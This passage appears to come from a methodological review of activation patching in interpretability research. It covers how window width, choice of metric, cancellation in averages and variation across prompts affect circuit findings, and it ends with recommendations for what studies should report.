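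Windows near the edges are also narrower, with six layers in the one centred on the first layer and five in the one centred on the last. This by itself would make the curve fall at both ends. The height of the peak also needs careful interpretation, because Zhang and Nanda found that a window's joint effect exceeds the sum of its layers' separate effects.

How the window is chosen matters even more. For each prompt, Meng and colleagues could usually find a window of MLP outputs that nearly restored the prediction. These best windows raised the probability of the right answer to 23.6% on average, close to the clean run's 27.0%, while the best fixed location raised it to only 15.0%. Part of this gap reflects real differences between prompts. But the highest of several hundred measurements will also be high partly by luck, so 23.6% overstates what a window chosen in advance would achieve. Repeating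 a trace with several widths takes little compute and shows which features of the map don't depend on the width.

### Probability, logit difference and KL divergence

A probability, a logit difference and a KL divergence can rank the same components in different orders. Start from a corrupted run in which "Mary" and "John" each have a probability of 10% and two other words have 40% each. Four imaginary patches then change the scores:

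| Patch | Probability of "Mary" | Logit difference, "Mary" minus "John" | KL divergence from the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Makes "Mary" 4 times as likely relative to the rest | 31% | 1.39 | 0.12 |
| Does this for both names | 25% | 0 | 0.19 |
| Makes "John" 4 times less likely relative to the rest | 11% | 1.39 | 0.06 |
| Moves 30 points from one other word to the other | 10% | 0 | 0.33 |

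The second patch makes the model more likely to predict a name without favouring either one, so the logit difference doesn't detect it. Heads 5.6 and 6.1 in the number task seem to have this kind of effect. The third patch only suppresses the rival name, so the probability of "Mary" barely changes. The KL divergence responds to any change in the output distribution, and here it is highest for the last patch, which has nothing to do with either name. It also doesn't show whether a patch helps or harms.

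Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues often use the loss on the actual next word, which depends only on the probability the model gives that word. They hope that fewer paths matter for this probability than for the whole distribution. The logit difference suits questions about how a model chooses between two names, while KL divergence suits the claim that a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.

Another drawback of probability is that it levels off as the logit difference grows. With only two possible answers, raising the logit difference from 0 to 2 increases the right answer's probability from 50% to 88%, but raising it from 4 to 6 increases the probability only from 98.2% to 99.8%. A head that adds 2 to the logit difference in both settings therefore has a large effect under denoising and almost none under noising, so using probability creates an interaction even though the contributions to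 the logit difference are additive.

Dividing an effect by the total effect gives a convenient percentage, but the percentage is unstable when the total is small. In Rai and Ganguly's experiment, the mean logit difference was 0.021 on clean jets and 0.089 on corrupted ones, a total effect of −0.068. One head scored 4.25, or 425% recovery. Restoring it lowered the logit difference by about 0.29, to roughly −0.20, but a reader who saw only the score would probably think the head strongly supports classifying jets as top jets.

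The total effect is probably so small because the sample contains both top jets and background jets. The same classifier reaches about +3.7 on top jets and −2.5 on background jets near the end of the network, so a mean of 0.021 can hardly come from top jets alone. Exchanging particles between jets should make top jets look less like top jets and background jets look more like them, and these changes cancel in the average.

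### Opposite effects in an average

The same cancellation can hide a single component. Here are two components' effects on the logit difference for four prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Mean | Mean size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | +3 | −3 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Component B | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Ranking by mean effect puts B first and may discard A, even though A can determine the answer on every one of these prompts. A ranking by mean absolute effect puts A first.

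Sometimes the experimenter wants the cancellation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of asking which of two animals is bigger. A component that favours common words will raise the score of the more common animal, whether or not it is the right answer. If half the prompts ask for the smaller animal, this component helps as often as it harms, so its mean effect disappears, while components that compare the animals' sizes keep theirs. This works only if the prompts are balanced. For general use, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend measures in which effects cannot cancel, such as average KL divergence.

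Measures that average absolute effects are also biased. A component whose effect is +0.1 or −0.1 at random has a mean effect near 0 but a mean absolute effect of 0.1. Irrelevant components therefore score above zero, and a large model has many of them. Reporting both means avoids most of the confusion.

### Variation across prompts, samples and methods

In the indirect-object circuit, denoising effects vary so much between prompts that only four of the 26 heads have a mean effect larger in magnitude than its standard deviation. The confidence intervals published by Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues imply that these four are the name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and the two negative name movers. Head 10.0, the third name mover, has a mean effect of 0.82 and a standard deviation of about 1.05. If its effects are normally distributed, restoring this head makes the answer worse on about one prompt in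 five.

The spread also depends on the direction of patching. Head 5.5 has a noising effect of 1.08 with a standard deviation of about 0.55, so its effect in the clean run is fairly consistent. Its denoising effect is 0.02, which is much smaller than the spread of that effect.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues cite earlier work in which evaluations of whole circuits also changed considerably with the ablation method, the prompt distribution and the subsample of data.

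In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) measured how much such choices can change the result. They looked for the components that cause code models to write Python when the prompt doesn't name a language. Their score is the probability of tokens that open code in a target language (Rust, C# or PHP) minus the probability of tokens that open Python code. They compared this score between matching prompts in the two languages, so the largest possible gap was 2.

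The average gap was about 1.6 on prompts built from four templates, which end where a function in the tagged language must begin. For the same models, the gap was at most 0.012 on pairs of naturally occurring programs. Those programs end where no function keyword is expected, so neither language's tokens get much probability. That left almost no total effect to divide, so none of the ten settings tested on these programs yielded a circuit that beat random sets of components.

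The number of components that the search could keep also changed the conclusion. Kumar and colleagues ranked components by how much damage replacing them with their means caused, gave the top 12 or the top 40 to the search for a circuit, and compared the result with 30 random sets of the same size. Only 1 of 15 combinations of model and language passed this comparison with 12 components, while 6 passed with 40, including that one.

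Four of those six circuits moved the score by less than 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, though, and only two moved it by more than 0.6, so circuits that passed the test had very different effect sizes across models. Since the 64 prompt pairs come from just four templates, they may be less independent than the statistical test assumes. The comparison with random sets is still worth copying. Rai and Ganguly also made this comparison and found that 8 of 200 random sets of six heads did at least as well as their six-head circuit.

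### What a study should report

Readers can't interpret the result "head 5.6 matters for completing numbers" without also knowing that adding noise to N lowers the chance of a number from 88.1% to 82.5%, while replacing N with a different number leaves it at 88.0%. A paper should therefore include its corrupted prompts in full and describe what they share with the clean ones. If it uses means, it should also list the prompts that were averaged.

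Researchers should report the raw outputs of the clean, corrupted and patched runs before any percentage of recovery. A histogram of the effects over prompts, or at least their standard deviation, would show whether the mean describes typical prompts. If a result depends on a search, researchers should repeat the search on new samples and with different limits on size or window width, and compare what it finds with random sets of the same size.

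Researchers reporting a path-specific effect must also specify which run supplies the values on each edge and which modules they froze or recomputed. They should give the effect of switching the receiver's other inputs along with the tested one, because the head that compares two labels appears important when either input is switched alone but is unaffected when both are switched. They should also report how often the receiver's activations fall outside their range on ordinary prompts.
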